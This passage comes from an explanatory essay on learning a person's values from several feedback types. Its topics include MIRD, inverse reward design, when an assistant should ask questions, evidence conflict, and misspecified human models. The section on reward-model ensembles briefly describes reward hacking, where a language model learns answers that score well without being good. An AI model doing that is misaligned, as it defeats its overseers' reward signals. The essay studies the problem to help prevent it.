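MIRD builds its distribution from behaviour instead of averaging the numbers in the two reward functions:

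1. It draws a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. It simulates a set of trajectories, with a share b from an agent that follows the first reward function and the rest from an agent that follows the second.
3. It fits one reward function to the whole set, using a version of the Boltzmann model, as if one person had produced all the trajectories.
4. It repeats these steps with new values of b to get many reward functions.

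Suppose one input always leads to cake and the other to toast. If b is 0.7, the simulated lunches are 70% cake. With β = 2, the fitted reward function scores cake ln(0.7 / 0.3) / 2 = 0.42 points higher than toast. If b is 0.2, toast scores 0.69 points higher. The researchers favoured values of b near 0 and 1 in their experiments, so that many of the fitted reward functions would score one food clearly higher.

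The first theorem is that each fitted reward function produces a mixture of the two inputs' behaviour, as measured by the average amount of each feature. The fitting method guarantees this because it matches the average features of the trajectories it receives. The theorem also solves the problem of the distant platter, because neither input makes Alice walk for an hour and so no fitted reward function does either.

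The second theorem follows from the first. If Alice's true reward function is a weighted sum of the same features, a mixture of two behaviours earns a weighted average of what each earns. Following any of the fitted reward functions is therefore no worse for her than following the worse of the two inputs.

This bound is little help when both inputs lead to bad choices. Suppose an hour is really worth 1 dollar to Alice, so that the four flights score −10, −7, −8 and −10. Her words lead to the 9-dollar flight and her past choices lead to the 1-dollar flight. These two flights tie for worst at −10, while simple averaging picks the best flight, at −7.

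MIRD can also fit a strange reward function here. If the simulated bookings are split evenly between the two extreme flights, the fitted reward function has to make both more attractive than the 2-dollar flight. A weighted sum of price and hours can do that only by rewarding higher prices and longer flights.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that MIRD can miss intermediate trade-offs when the inputs conflict on more than one feature. Their variant, MIRD-IF, simulates agents for the two input reward functions and for every mixed-weight one. In the flight example, an hour is worth 1 dollar under both mixed-weight functions, so the 2-dollar flight becomes possible. But when both inputs lead to the same behaviour, MIRD-IF guarantees that behaviour only if every mixed-weight function leads to it too.

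### Making dough and then stopping

The researchers tested these methods in a simulated kitchen where an agent can turn flour into dough and dough into either cake or avocado toast. It can also turn flour directly into pasta. None of these steps is reversible.

To choose an action, the agent scores each one by its expected long-run reward minus a penalty for lost options. For each possible reward function, the agent calculates how much the action would reduce the reward it could still achieve, compared with doing nothing. The penalty is the average of these losses over the distribution of reward functions, multiplied by a number that sets how cautious the agent is.

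Suppose there is dough on the counter, and the agent thinks it equally likely that only cake is worth 1 point or that only toast is. Making cake has an expected reward of 0.5, but it gives up a 50% chance of a 1-point toast. That is an expected loss of 0.5, so with a caution setting of 1, making cake scores 0. Waiting keeps both options and scores almost 0.5, so the agent waits. Making the dough carried no such penalty, because both foods need it.

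In the main test of balance, one reward function gave 1 point for toast and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 points for cake. The researchers wanted the agent to make dough and then stop. Adding the two reward functions always led the agent to make toast, because toast had the larger reward. MIRD and MIRD-IF produced the intended behaviour over a wider range of values than the methods that worked directly with the reward numbers.

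Sometimes, though, an agent using MIRD or MIRD-IF did nothing at all, which is safe but not very helpful. If every simulated trajectory in a set happened to include making toast, the fitted reward function could give dough a negative reward, and the agent avoided making it.

Another test shows a trade-off that no method avoids. Both reward functions now gave 1 point for pasta, but one also gave 3 points for cake and the other gave 3 for toast. Since neither would lead the agent to make pasta, the agent could trust their agreement and make dough, as it did with MIRD. But if both 3-point rewards were mistakes, pasta could be the best meal, and the agent should leave the flour alone, as it did with MIRD-IF. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the more a method relies on what both inputs agree on, the less protection it gives when both are wrong.

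### Using the uncertainty to ask a question

A wide distribution is useful only if it changes how the program acts. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which inspired MIRD, points out that maximising expected reward over several possible reward functions is the same as maximising their average. If the assistant gives equal probability to the two reward functions for flights and maximises expected reward, it books the 2-dollar flight, just as it would if it averaged them.

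Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a simulated robot plan for the worst case among the possible reward functions. The robot's designer had considered grass and dirt but not lava, and the robot mostly avoided lava because some of the possible reward functions penalized it heavily. The researchers note that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be a key part of the solution.

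An assistant has to decide when a question is worth interrupting the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of asking with the value of acting now. It estimates the chance that the user will correct an action as 1 minus the probability of the most likely intention. In the earlier calculation, three cake lunches and one remark gave a 98% probability that Alice preferred cake, so the estimated chance of a correction would be 2%. If cake and toast were equally likely, it would be 50%.

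Suppose the right lunch is worth 1 point, the wrong one is worth 0, and Alice will answer truthfully. At 98% confidence, asking is worthwhile only if interrupting her subtracts less than 0.02 points, while at 50% the threshold is 0.5. False confidence from joint inference can therefore keep the system from asking the question that would reveal its mistake.

### Choosing a response and keeping a record

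Joint inference works best when the sources are incomplete rather than contradictory. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to design reward functions for simulated robots, either one that had to work in several training environments or a separate one for each. A program then combined the separate reward functions by multiplying their likelihoods to infer a single underlying one. In the main studies, designing them separately took 51% less time on average, and the gap between the resulting behaviour in new environments and the best possible behaviour was 70% smaller. The separate reward functions often had different numbers, but each only had to produce good behaviour in its own environment, so one underlying reward function could explain them all.

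Joint inference also suits frequent, low-stakes decisions, where a wrong guess soon leads to a correction and constant questions would annoy the user. If Alice's assistant orders cake and she sends it back, little is lost. Averaging is a reasonable shortcut when the reward functions are on a common scale, their errors are unrelated and a compromise between them makes sense, as it may for flights. A compromise makes less sense between two medical treatments, where half of each could be worse than either. When a mistake would be serious or irreversible and nobody knows which source is wrong, the assistant should widen its uncertainty and ask the user.

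A program that uses joint inference can still keep a record of the conflict. Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013), in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, developed a suitable method for medical statistics, where researchers combine many indirect sources to estimate quantities such as the prevalence of HIV. They split the evidence about a shared quantity into two independent groups, infer the quantity from each group alone, and look at the difference δ between the two results. The conflict p-value is:

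2 × the smaller of P(δ ≤ 0) and P(δ > 0)

A small value means the two groups disagree by more than their uncertainty can explain. In the earlier example, estimates of 4.5 and 5.5 dollars per hour led to the same joint conclusion as estimates of 1 and 9 dollars, but the conflict p-value is 0.48 for the first pair and about 0.00000002 for the second. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) notes that this method can locate a conflict but that other statistics could better describe its nature.

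For each feedback type, the record should therefore also include the reward function inferred from that type alone, how much worse the joint reward function predicts that type, and the assumed β or other noise settings. For MAVRL, this would mean training four extra reward models. That would take little time at the scale Baur and colleagues tested, where training one took about 5 seconds on the grids and 47 seconds for the spacecraft.

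Above all, the record should show which decisions would change if the program left out one type of feedback. Without Alice's remark, the assistant would assign a 99.8% probability to her preferring cake, and without her lunches, it would assign an 88% probability to her preferring toast. All the feedback together gives a 98% probability that she prefers cake. The assistant should still ask her before ordering if it has time, because leaving out her lunches would reverse its conclusion.

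## What agreement between feedback types proves

Suppose Alice's assistant asks her what she wants for lunch, and her answer, her comparisons in the app and her orders for next week all favour toast. The assistant's designer will naturally trust the human models more, by an amount that depends on how likely the same agreement would have been if the models were wrong.

### The arithmetic of an agreement

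Call the human models sound if they lead to a reward function close to the person's true one. Suppose a designer starts with a probability of 0.5 that the models for two feedback types are sound. If they are, the two types agree 90% of the time, and limited feedback or random errors spoil the agreement in the other 10%. If the models are faulty, the types agree only 10% of the time, because each goes wrong in its own way. After an agreement, Bayes' rule gives:

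P(sound | agreement) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

A shared error is a mistake that distorts the inferences from several feedback types in the same direction. If the likely faults are of this kind, faulty models might lead to agreement 80% of the time:

P(sound | agreement) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

The designer has then learned almost nothing. In the bakery example, if Alice had also discounted at 0.5 when she answered the app, she would have picked the kiosk both times, and a program that assumed 0.9 would have inferred the same wrong reward function from both feedback types.

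A disagreement would change the designer's mind more than agreement would. With the same shared error, sound models disagree 10% of the time and faulty ones 20%, so a disagreement lowers the probability that the models are sound from 0.5 to 0.33.

Designers rarely know in advance which kind of fault to expect. Suppose they give separate faults and shared errors a probability of 25% each, and the two types then agree:

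| | Before | After an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The human models are sound | 50% | 67% |
| They are faulty in separate ways | 25% | 4% |
| They have a shared error | 25% | 30% |

The agreement almost rules out separate faults, but a shared error is now slightly more likely than it was before.

All of these chances are invented. A designer could estimate real ones by simulating people with particular faults, running both inferences and counting how often they agree, but only for faults the designer has thought of.

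### Convergent validity

Psychologists have long treated agreement between methods as evidence that the methods measure something real. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske named this idea convergent validity in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They also called for discriminant validity, which means measures of different traits should not correlate too closely. Researchers can check both by measuring several traits, each with several methods.

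Suppose a company estimates how much each of 500 users cares about healthy food and about saving time, once from what they say and once from what they choose. The two estimates for healthy food have a correlation of 0.5. That looks encouraging if the estimate for healthy food from users' words has a correlation of only 0.1 with the estimate for saving time from their choices. If that correlation is also 0.5, the words and the choices may both reflect something else, such as a wish to look sensible.

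This check can therefore reveal some shared errors, but only those that affect more than one value. If everyone exaggerates only their love of vegetables, both correlations could look fine. The two values may also be truly related, in which case a high correlation between them doesn't indicate an error.

Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are more ways to disagree. Suppose two methods each give the wrong answer 20% of the time, independently. If the only possible answers are cake and toast, two wrong methods always agree, so the answer they agree on is right 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94% of the time. If there are ten possible answers, and a wrong method is equally likely to give any of the nine wrong ones, the answer they agree on is right 99.3% of the time. So it is better evidence if Alice's bookings and her comparisons both put an hour at about 0.80 dollars than if both favour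 the same flight. A shared error removes this advantage, because it leads both methods to the same wrong number.

### Varied evidence and its exceptions

Philosophers of science call a more general version of this idea the variety-of-evidence thesis. It holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence does. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier describe two kinds of variety. Sources can be unreliable for different reasons, or they can provide evidence about different consequences of the hypothesis.

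The thesis sounds obvious, but Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found exceptions to it. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or gives random answers. One of their examples uses these numbers:

- The hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5.
- A testable consequence holds 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false.
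- Each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable.
- An unreliable instrument reports that the consequence holds 20% of the time, whatever the truth.

Two positive reports from one instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.80, while two from independent instruments raise it only to 0.77. An instrument that answers at random would rarely give two positive reports, so the second report is evidence that the instrument is reliable. For tests of a single consequence, two reports from one instrument give more support than two from independent instruments whenever (1 − r)(1 − a) is more than 0.5, where r is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive report. This can happen only if each instrument is more likely to be unreliable than reliable.

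In the same way, asking Alice one question twice can show that she isn't tapping the screen at random. But it can't show whether the app's wording pushes her towards toast, because it would do so both times. In *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013), Claveau therefore treats an unreliable source as one with a fixed bias. With Bovens and Hartmann's numbers, this reverses the result:

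| If a source is unreliable, it | Two reports from one source | One report from each of two independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| answers at random | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| always leans the same way | 0.65 | 0.77 |

If the source has a fixed bias, a second report on the same point adds nothing to the 0.65 that a single report already gives. A fixed bias seems closer to the faults that matter in value learning, such as temptation or a wish to impress.

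Even with fixed biases, a more varied set of reports can be weaker evidence. One of Claveau and Grenier's numerical examples fits a person who makes virtuous claims. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Alice wants to live healthily. She says she runs before work, which is true of 33% of people who want to live healthily and 1% of everyone else. There is a 75% chance that her reports are accurate. If they aren't, there is a 33% chance that she claims every healthy habit someone mentions and a 67% chance that she denies them all.

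After her claim about running, the probability that she wants to live healthily rises to 0.79. If she then claims a different, equally rare habit, such as never eating sugar, that probability falls to 0.67. Few health-conscious people have both habits, so the probability that she is saying whatever sounds good, which rose from 0.08 to 0.39 after the first claim, rises to 0.67 after the second. If she had only repeated that she runs, the probability that she wants to live healthily would have stayed at 0.79.

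Such reversals occur in 28% of the possible settings of the model when both reports come from one source, and in 18% when they come from independent sources. They can occur only if the consequence is absent more often when the hypothesis is false than it is present when the hypothesis is true. Running before work meets this condition, because only 33% of health-conscious people do it, while 99% of other people don't. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

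Other researchers have tried to defend more of the variety-of-evidence thesis. Osimani and Landes (2021), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, allow reliable instruments to make random errors as well, and find that the thesis fails under a considerably smaller range of conditions. *Variety of Evidence* (2020) measures variety with entropy, and the thesis holds in many but not all of its models.

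An older approach, which may be more useful to a designer, counts evidence as varied if it rules out many rival hypotheses. *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses* reports that this definition supports the thesis, though only within a relatively narrow domain. By this standard, a second type of feedback from Alice is valuable to the extent that it would look different under a rival explanation. If temptation explains her cake lunches, a thousand more lunches at the same counter will look like the first ten, but orders she places privately a week ahead should look different.

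### When small errors in the human model matter

A shared error would be less worrying if small mistakes in a human model always led to small mistakes in the inferred reward function. In 2022, Skalse and Abate studied which mistakes in the human model a program can tolerate when it learns from demonstrations. They assumed unlimited demonstrations, so any remaining error comes from the human model or ambiguity that the demonstrations cannot resolve.

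A program that assumes Boltzmann choice can still identify the best behaviour under any pattern of errors in which the person takes the best action more often than any other. If it must rank all behaviour correctly, it tolerates only a wrong value for the rationality parameter β. A program that assumes perfect choice tolerates no mistakes in either case.

With one feedback type and unlimited data, a wrong β is harmless because it only stretches or shrinks the reward function, which leaves the ranking unchanged. β mattered so much in Alice's case because her words and lunches conflicted, and when two feedback types conflict, β also determines how much each one counts.

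As the café example showed, none of the standard human models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Nor are they robust to wrong assumptions about what people's actions lead to. In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that an assumed discount factor, however close to the true one, doesn't guarantee nearly correct behaviour, although they had expected in 2022 that a nearly correct one would. On a scale from 0 (the same ranking of behaviour) to 1 (the opposite ranking), they could not guarantee an error below 0.5.

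With different numbers, the café example also shows how a tiny mistake can matter. Suppose Alice discounts at 0.89 and the program assumes 0.90. One reward function gives her 10 points for going from the café to her desk. Another gives her 890 points for arriving at the café and takes away 990 when she leaves it. Both give 4 points for walking straight to her desk:

| | Café trip, first reward function | Café trip, second reward function | Direct trip |
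|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.89 | 8.9 | 890 − 0.89 × 990 = 8.9 | 4 |
| Discount factor 0.90 | 9.0 | 890 − 0.90 × 990 = −1.0 | 4 |

Alice goes to the café under either reward function, but the program predicts that she would skip it under the second. If the second is her true reward function, the program will reject it.

Few people can have values like these, with huge rewards and penalties that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such reward functions might avoid the problem, but a designer would have to be sure that this didn't exclude the person's true reward function. Another feedback type could also help. If Alice compared unfinished trips by their reward so far, the program could learn from her answers whether arriving at the café was worth 890 points. Comparisons of complete trips would not help if the program assumed the wrong discount factor for those too.

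Skalse and Abate also prove that under any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, two people can behave almost identically but have opposite reward functions. For example, one person might pick cake 50.1% of the time and another 49.9%. Their preferences are opposite, but if their choices follow the Boltzmann formula with an ordinary β, neither loses much by getting the option they like less, which makes the theorem less alarming.

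Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a similar result for a limited number of demonstrations when people choose actions on a continuous scale. For any assumed human model and any set of demonstrations, there is a hypothetical human who fits the model almost perfectly but for whom the inferred reward function has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

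Suppose Alice sets a slider between 0 for all toast and 1 for all cake, and the program observes that she chose 0.7314. Suppose also that she behaves as the program assumes, except that if she loves toast, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to land in a tiny interval around 0.7314. If the interval is a trillionth of the slider's length, she lands there only about once in a thousand tries, so her overall behaviour hardly differs from the model. But a program that accounted for this quirk would treat 0.7314 as overwhelming evidence that she loves toast.

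Nobody is likely to have a quirk at exactly the point a program happens to observe, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge this. They also prove a more encouraging result under stricter conditions:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × D

Here D measures how much the person's behaviour differs from the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person visits. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The number c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward parameters change. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.08, and halving D halves this limit.

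The main condition is strong log-concavity. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. For instance, if Alice prefers cake to toast, making cake better should never lead her to choose toast. Hong and colleagues find the condition plausible for many natural biases, but also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

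They extend the guarantee to people who are too short-sighted. With |A| possible actions, rewards no larger than R_max, and assumed and true discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, they prove:

D ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max · |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

The limit shrinks to 0 as the discount factors approach each other, but it can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of up to 10 points and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the limit is about 36. A model that predicts even odds for someone who always makes the same choice has a D of only 0.69, so this guarantee has little practical value.

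Their experiments are more reassuring than the formula. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then tried to infer the pad's location from the program's behaviour. The error in the inferred location fell as they moved the assumed human model from near-perfect play towards the program's actual play, and small errors in the model caused no sudden failures. However, the researchers had to infer only the pad's location, which is far simpler than a person's values.

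Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which real problems rarely have. They also point out that two reward functions can have similar parameters and still rank behaviour very differently. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on their guarantee when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing.

The two groups ask partly different questions. Skalse and Abate study what a designer can guarantee for every possible reward function, while Hong and colleagues study what usually happens when the errors are natural. Neither set of results implies that two feedback types will disagree when their human models are slightly wrong. If both models contain the same small error, the two types may well agree, and whether the error matters then depends on the person's true reward function.

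### Words and comparisons are behaviour too

An even more basic objection to relying on agreement is Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone can't separate what someone wants from how irrational they are, even with a preference for simple explanations. They assume that the program already has a full description of what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more observations can't help. Drawing on an earlier result about corrupted rewards, they add that whatever the program then does, its loss of reward could be at least half the largest loss possible.

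Asking Alice doesn't avoid the problem, because saying "toast" or tapping an option in an app is also something she does. This seems to follow from Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of behaviour, though they don't draw this conclusion about speech. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) likewise count gestures made to communicate a goal as behaviour from which a program can infer rewards.

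Suppose Alice eats toast, picks toast in the app and says she wants toast. Two explanations fit equally well. The obvious one is that she prefers toast and acts, answers and speaks accordingly. The reversed one is that she prefers cake and does the opposite of what she wants in all three cases. The reversed explanation needs only two extra minus signs, one to reverse her reward function and one to reverse the rule that connects it to everything she does, and adding a fourth feedback type would not require another.

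Having separate streams of data, such as Alice's lunches and her words, helps only if the designer has some reason to rule out certain human models for at least one of them. Skalse and Abate describe the theorem as concerning a reward function and a human model learned together from a single stream. But the same problem arises with two streams if the program may choose any human model for each, because it can then reverse its interpretation of both.

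Alice's own account of her irrationality can't settle the matter either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. In another, people changed their minds about which answer to a decision problem was rational after hearing an argument for one of them.

### What modest assumptions can restore

Hardly anyone would believe that Alice sabotages every lunch and lies about it afterwards. Armstrong and Mindermann don't believe such things about people either, and they hope a few minimal assumptions will let a program learn the rest.

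A weak assumption can be enough to infer what someone prefers. Suppose the designer assumes only that when Alice orders privately a week ahead, she picks the food she prefers 60% of the time, and that her orders are independent. If she orders toast 9 times out of 10, the odds in favour of toast are (0.6 / 0.4)⁸, or about 26 to 1. The program can then learn about her behaviour elsewhere. If she eats cake at 18 of 20 lunches, it can conclude that she usually gives in to temptation at the counter, which the designer never assumed.

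The result now depends on the 60% figure. If Alice picked her preferred food only 40% of the time when she ordered ahead, the same ten orders would favour cake by 26 to 1. With either figure, collecting more orders would only make the program more confident.

Skalse and Abate's 2022 result about Boltzmann choice holds more generally under a modest assumption. If people take the best action more often than any other in every situation, unlimited demonstrations reveal the best action, even if the rest of the human model is wrong. The program must still know the person's discount factor and what the actions lead to. It also can't rely on its ranking of the other actions, which it would need if the best one became unavailable.

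Agreement becomes useful evidence again once such an assumption rules out the strangest explanations. How much it proves then depends on whether the remaining explanations, such as temptation, impatience and a wish to impress, would have produced the same agreement. Schwarzer and colleagues avoid assuming a human model by training on behaviour whose true rewards are already known, but knowing those rewards requires evidence from outside the feedback.

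### Shared errors in ensembles of reward models

AI developers also use agreement as a safeguard when they train an ensemble, a group of reward models for the same job. They may average the models' scores, or use the lowest score so that an answer rates well only if every model gives it a high score. Either method works best if the models make different mistakes.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by studying whether ensembles of reward models prevent reward hacking, in which a language model learns to produce answers that score well without being good. In some ensembles, the reward models differed only in the random choices made during fine-tuning, the last stage of training. In others, they also differed in pretraining, the much longer stage in which they learn from general text. Both kinds of ensemble reduced reward hacking, and the more varied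 ones worked better. Neither eliminated it, because all the models in an ensemble sometimes made similar errors.

A simple formula shows why adding more models may not help. Suppose each model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error of the average over n models then has variance:

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance by 40%, but averaging a million would reduce it by only 50%. The models' disagreement also understates how wrong they might be, because the spread of their scores around their average reflects only the error they don't share, which here is half of the variance. If they all overrate long answers by the same amount, for example, the spread doesn't change.

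Afrin and Shihab (2026) later reached the same conclusion about averaging in their work on ensembles of AI judges. Demonstrations, comparisons and verbal statements should share fewer errors than reward models trained on the same comparisons, because they depend on different models of human behavior. But a program may interpret them all with the same neural network, as MAVRL does, so a mistake in the network could affect every type. Different types can also fail at the same time for separate reasons. When Baur and colleagues corrupted all four feedback types at once, MAVRL kept only about half of its normal performance.

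### Which errors a consistency check can find

With enough feedback, and questions on which the candidate reward functions make different predictions, comparing feedback types can expose:

- **A bias in one feedback type**, such as temptation that affects Alice's lunches but not her advance orders.
- **A wrong choice set**, if another feedback type shows her the missing option.
- **A wrong grounding**, such as taking "the shortest flight" to mean the shortest at any price, when her bookings depend on price.
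- **Biases in opposite directions**, even if they would cancel out in an average.
- **A missing feature** that affects one feedback type more than another.

Comparing feedback types cannot by itself expose:

- **A shared bias**, such as a wish to look healthy that affects what Alice says, picks and orders equally.
- **A wrong discount factor or false belief** that distorts every type in the same way.
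- **A complete reversal**, in which she does, picks and says the opposite of what she wants.
- **A mistake in the learning program** that affects its interpretation of all the feedback equally.
- **A preference that none of the feedback tests**, such as whether Alice would give up toast for a coin flip between cake and nothing.
- **A preference created by the questions**, if each way of asking leads her to construct the same answer.

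## Checking the human model with evidence from outside it

If one mistaken assumption distorts the values inferred from every type of feedback, comparing the types cannot reveal the mistake. A researcher can still catch it by observing the person in a situation where their reward is already known, or by finding a signal that the mistake does not affect.

In the bakery example, a program that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 draws the same wrong conclusion from Alice's walk and from her answer in the app if she is equally impatient in both. Suppose the researcher replaces the snacks with cash, 10 dollars four streets away and 4 dollars one street away, and Alice goes for the 4 dollars. If every dollar is worth the same to her and she makes no random errors, her choice implies:

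10 · γ⁴ < 4 · γ, so γ < 0.74

A single choice has ruled out a discount factor of 0.9, because this time the rewards were known and the discount factor was the only unknown. The researcher now has to assume that Alice is equally impatient for cash and cake.

### Fitting β to a known reward

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues use the same idea to estimate β in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They give a person a reward function to pursue, collect feedback of each type, and find the β that makes that feedback most probable. They then use these values of β to infer an unknown reward function.

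For example, suppose a researcher tells Alice that one option is worth 1 point more than another. If Alice picks the better option in 15 of 20 comparisons, the best estimate of β for comparisons is ln(15 / 5) = 1.10. If she reaches it in 12 of 20 demonstrations, the best estimate for demonstrations is ln(12 / 8) = 0.41. Without calibration, a designer might have used the same β for both.

The researchers first tested this on simulated people in a grid of coloured tiles, where each reward function assigned points to each colour. The program fitted β to five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, then received five more about an unknown one. They tried demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. When the simulated people made many errors, fitting β worked much better than using the common default of 1, and about as well as using the true β.

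### Why a low guess is safer than a high one

Suppose Alice prefers toast to cake by 1 point and her true β is 1, so she picks toast 73% of the time. A program starts with even odds on which food she prefers by 1 point, and sees her choose once. The table gives the average log loss of its conclusion, where lower is better and ignoring her choice would score 0.69:

| Assumed β | Average log loss |
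|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1.35 |

If β is set five times too high, the program does worse than if it ignored Alice altogether, because it assigns almost all the probability to the wrong answer whenever she makes a mistake. Setting β five times too low only wastes some of the evidence.

Ghosal and colleagues prove a more general version. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains one of the best explanations of their feedback whatever β the program assumes. But the probability of any mistake under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for a different learning method. With few demonstrations, that method worked best when it assumed that the demonstrator was less reliable than they were.

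However, a low guess for β can do harm when feedback types conflict, because lowering β for one type gives the other more influence. With β at 2 for everything, Alice's three cake lunches and one remark gave a 98% probability that she prefers cake. If a cautious designer lowers β to 0.5 for lunches and leaves it at 2 for words, the program assigns a 62% probability to toast.

The assumed β also matters when a program decides what kind of feedback to ask for. In the simulations, demonstrations were the most informative when people were reliable, but comparisons were more informative when people made many errors. A careless demonstrator can take many different routes, many of which reveal little about the reward function. With a comparison, the program can choose two options that matter.

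### Biases that β cannot absorb

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Some were short-sighted, some gave too much weight to the most intense moments of an experience, and some were too optimistic. Their remaining errors followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the default value, so any benefit from fitting β had to come from compensating for the bias.

For demonstrations, fitting β helped with the first two biases but not with optimism. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that an agent missed by following the inferred reward function. For people who were both short-sighted and drawn to intense moments, this share was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases, each with a standard error of about 0.1.

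The β that best fit short-sighted people was roughly the same whichever reward function they were pursuing, so a β fitted to one reward function also suited another. For optimistic people, the best β changed with the reward function, and no value of β made a Boltzmann model behave much like the most optimistic of them.

A close fit to behaviour didn't guarantee that the program would infer the right reward function. With a discount factor of 0.1, the Boltzmann formula matched people's behaviour well, and the fitted β carried over to new reward functions. But the program still inferred rewards less accurately than one with an exact model of the bias, because almost every candidate reward function explained the behaviour equally well, so a good match didn't help identify the true one.

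Calibration can therefore correct mistaken estimates of how reliable each feedback type is, even when they are all too high. But it can't correct a bias in a particular direction unless the human model has a parameter for that bias, as it did for impatience in the cash example.

### Whether an assigned goal can stand in for a person's own

Ghosal and colleagues tried calibration on seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person received five reward functions and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. To demonstrate, they steered a marker with the arrow keys at six steps a second, and it kept sliding whenever they didn't press a key. Comparisons had no time limit. For each reward function, the researchers fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four.

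Fitting β significantly improved the inferred rewards for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the program chose which type of feedback to use (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were close to perfect. The researchers had deliberately made demonstrations harder, so the study shows that calibration can detect a difference in difficulty, but not how large such differences usually are. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values will be too small if the tests treated each person's trials as independent.

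The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes one can "incept" a reward function into someone's head. This seems reasonable for some errors, since someone who presses the wrong key or misjudges a route will probably do so whether the goal is their own or the experimenter's.

Calibrating on a task with assigned rewards doesn't detect temptation. If a researcher tells Alice that toast earns 3 points and cake earns 1, she will pick toast almost every time, because points for imaginary cake aren't tempting. The estimate of β will be high, and a program that applies it to her real lunches will treat every slice of cake as a considered choice. Calibration would then worsen the error it was supposed to correct. It would also miss a wish to impress friends, since nobody admires Alice for following an experimenter's instructions.

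The researcher could instead calibrate in the café by paying Alice 5 dollars for every lunch at which she eats toast. If she still takes cake on 6 days out of 20, she may be giving in to temptation, or she may like cake enough to give up the 5 dollars. To rule out the second explanation, the researcher needs to know roughly how much she likes cake, which is what the program was trying to infer.

Horter and colleagues avoid assigned goals, but their method relies instead on a language model to decide which judgements look biased.

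### Treating repeated behaviour as one choice

All the examples so far treat each choice as a fresh one. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, assume instead that a person chooses a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every situation, and then sticks to it:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β · expected reward of the policy)

In their example, someone can walk to the office by three routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes route A four days in a row. The ordinary Boltzmann formula still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats the four walks as unrelated mistakes. The new model predicts route A.

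This could greatly reduce the false confidence that came from Alice's ten cake lunches, which gave odds of about 485 million to 1 with β = 2. If she settled on a lunch habit once and kept to it, the ten lunches count as one choice and the odds are only 7.4 to 1. Her one remark about toast, with the same β, would bring the odds back to even.

Laidlaw and Dragan build the model without human data, but they need to know the reward function and how the environment works. They train a neural network to produce many different policies that all earn a high reward, and treat these as the habits a person might have. As they watch someone act, they give more weight to the policies that match the person's actions.

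They tested the new model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The score is a known reward, so the test measures how well each human model predicts behaviour from reward. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as a program trained on recordings of other people playing in the same kitchens, although it learned only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

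Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if a model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't infer the right reward from behaviour alone. They expect their model to improve reward inference but leave testing this to future work. The model avoids counting one repeated mistake many times, an error that could affect inferences from lunches, comparisons and remarks. But it assumes that people are consistent and that better habits are more common than worse ones. The second assumption is false at Alice's café if most people there give in to the cake.

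### Learning the human model from examples

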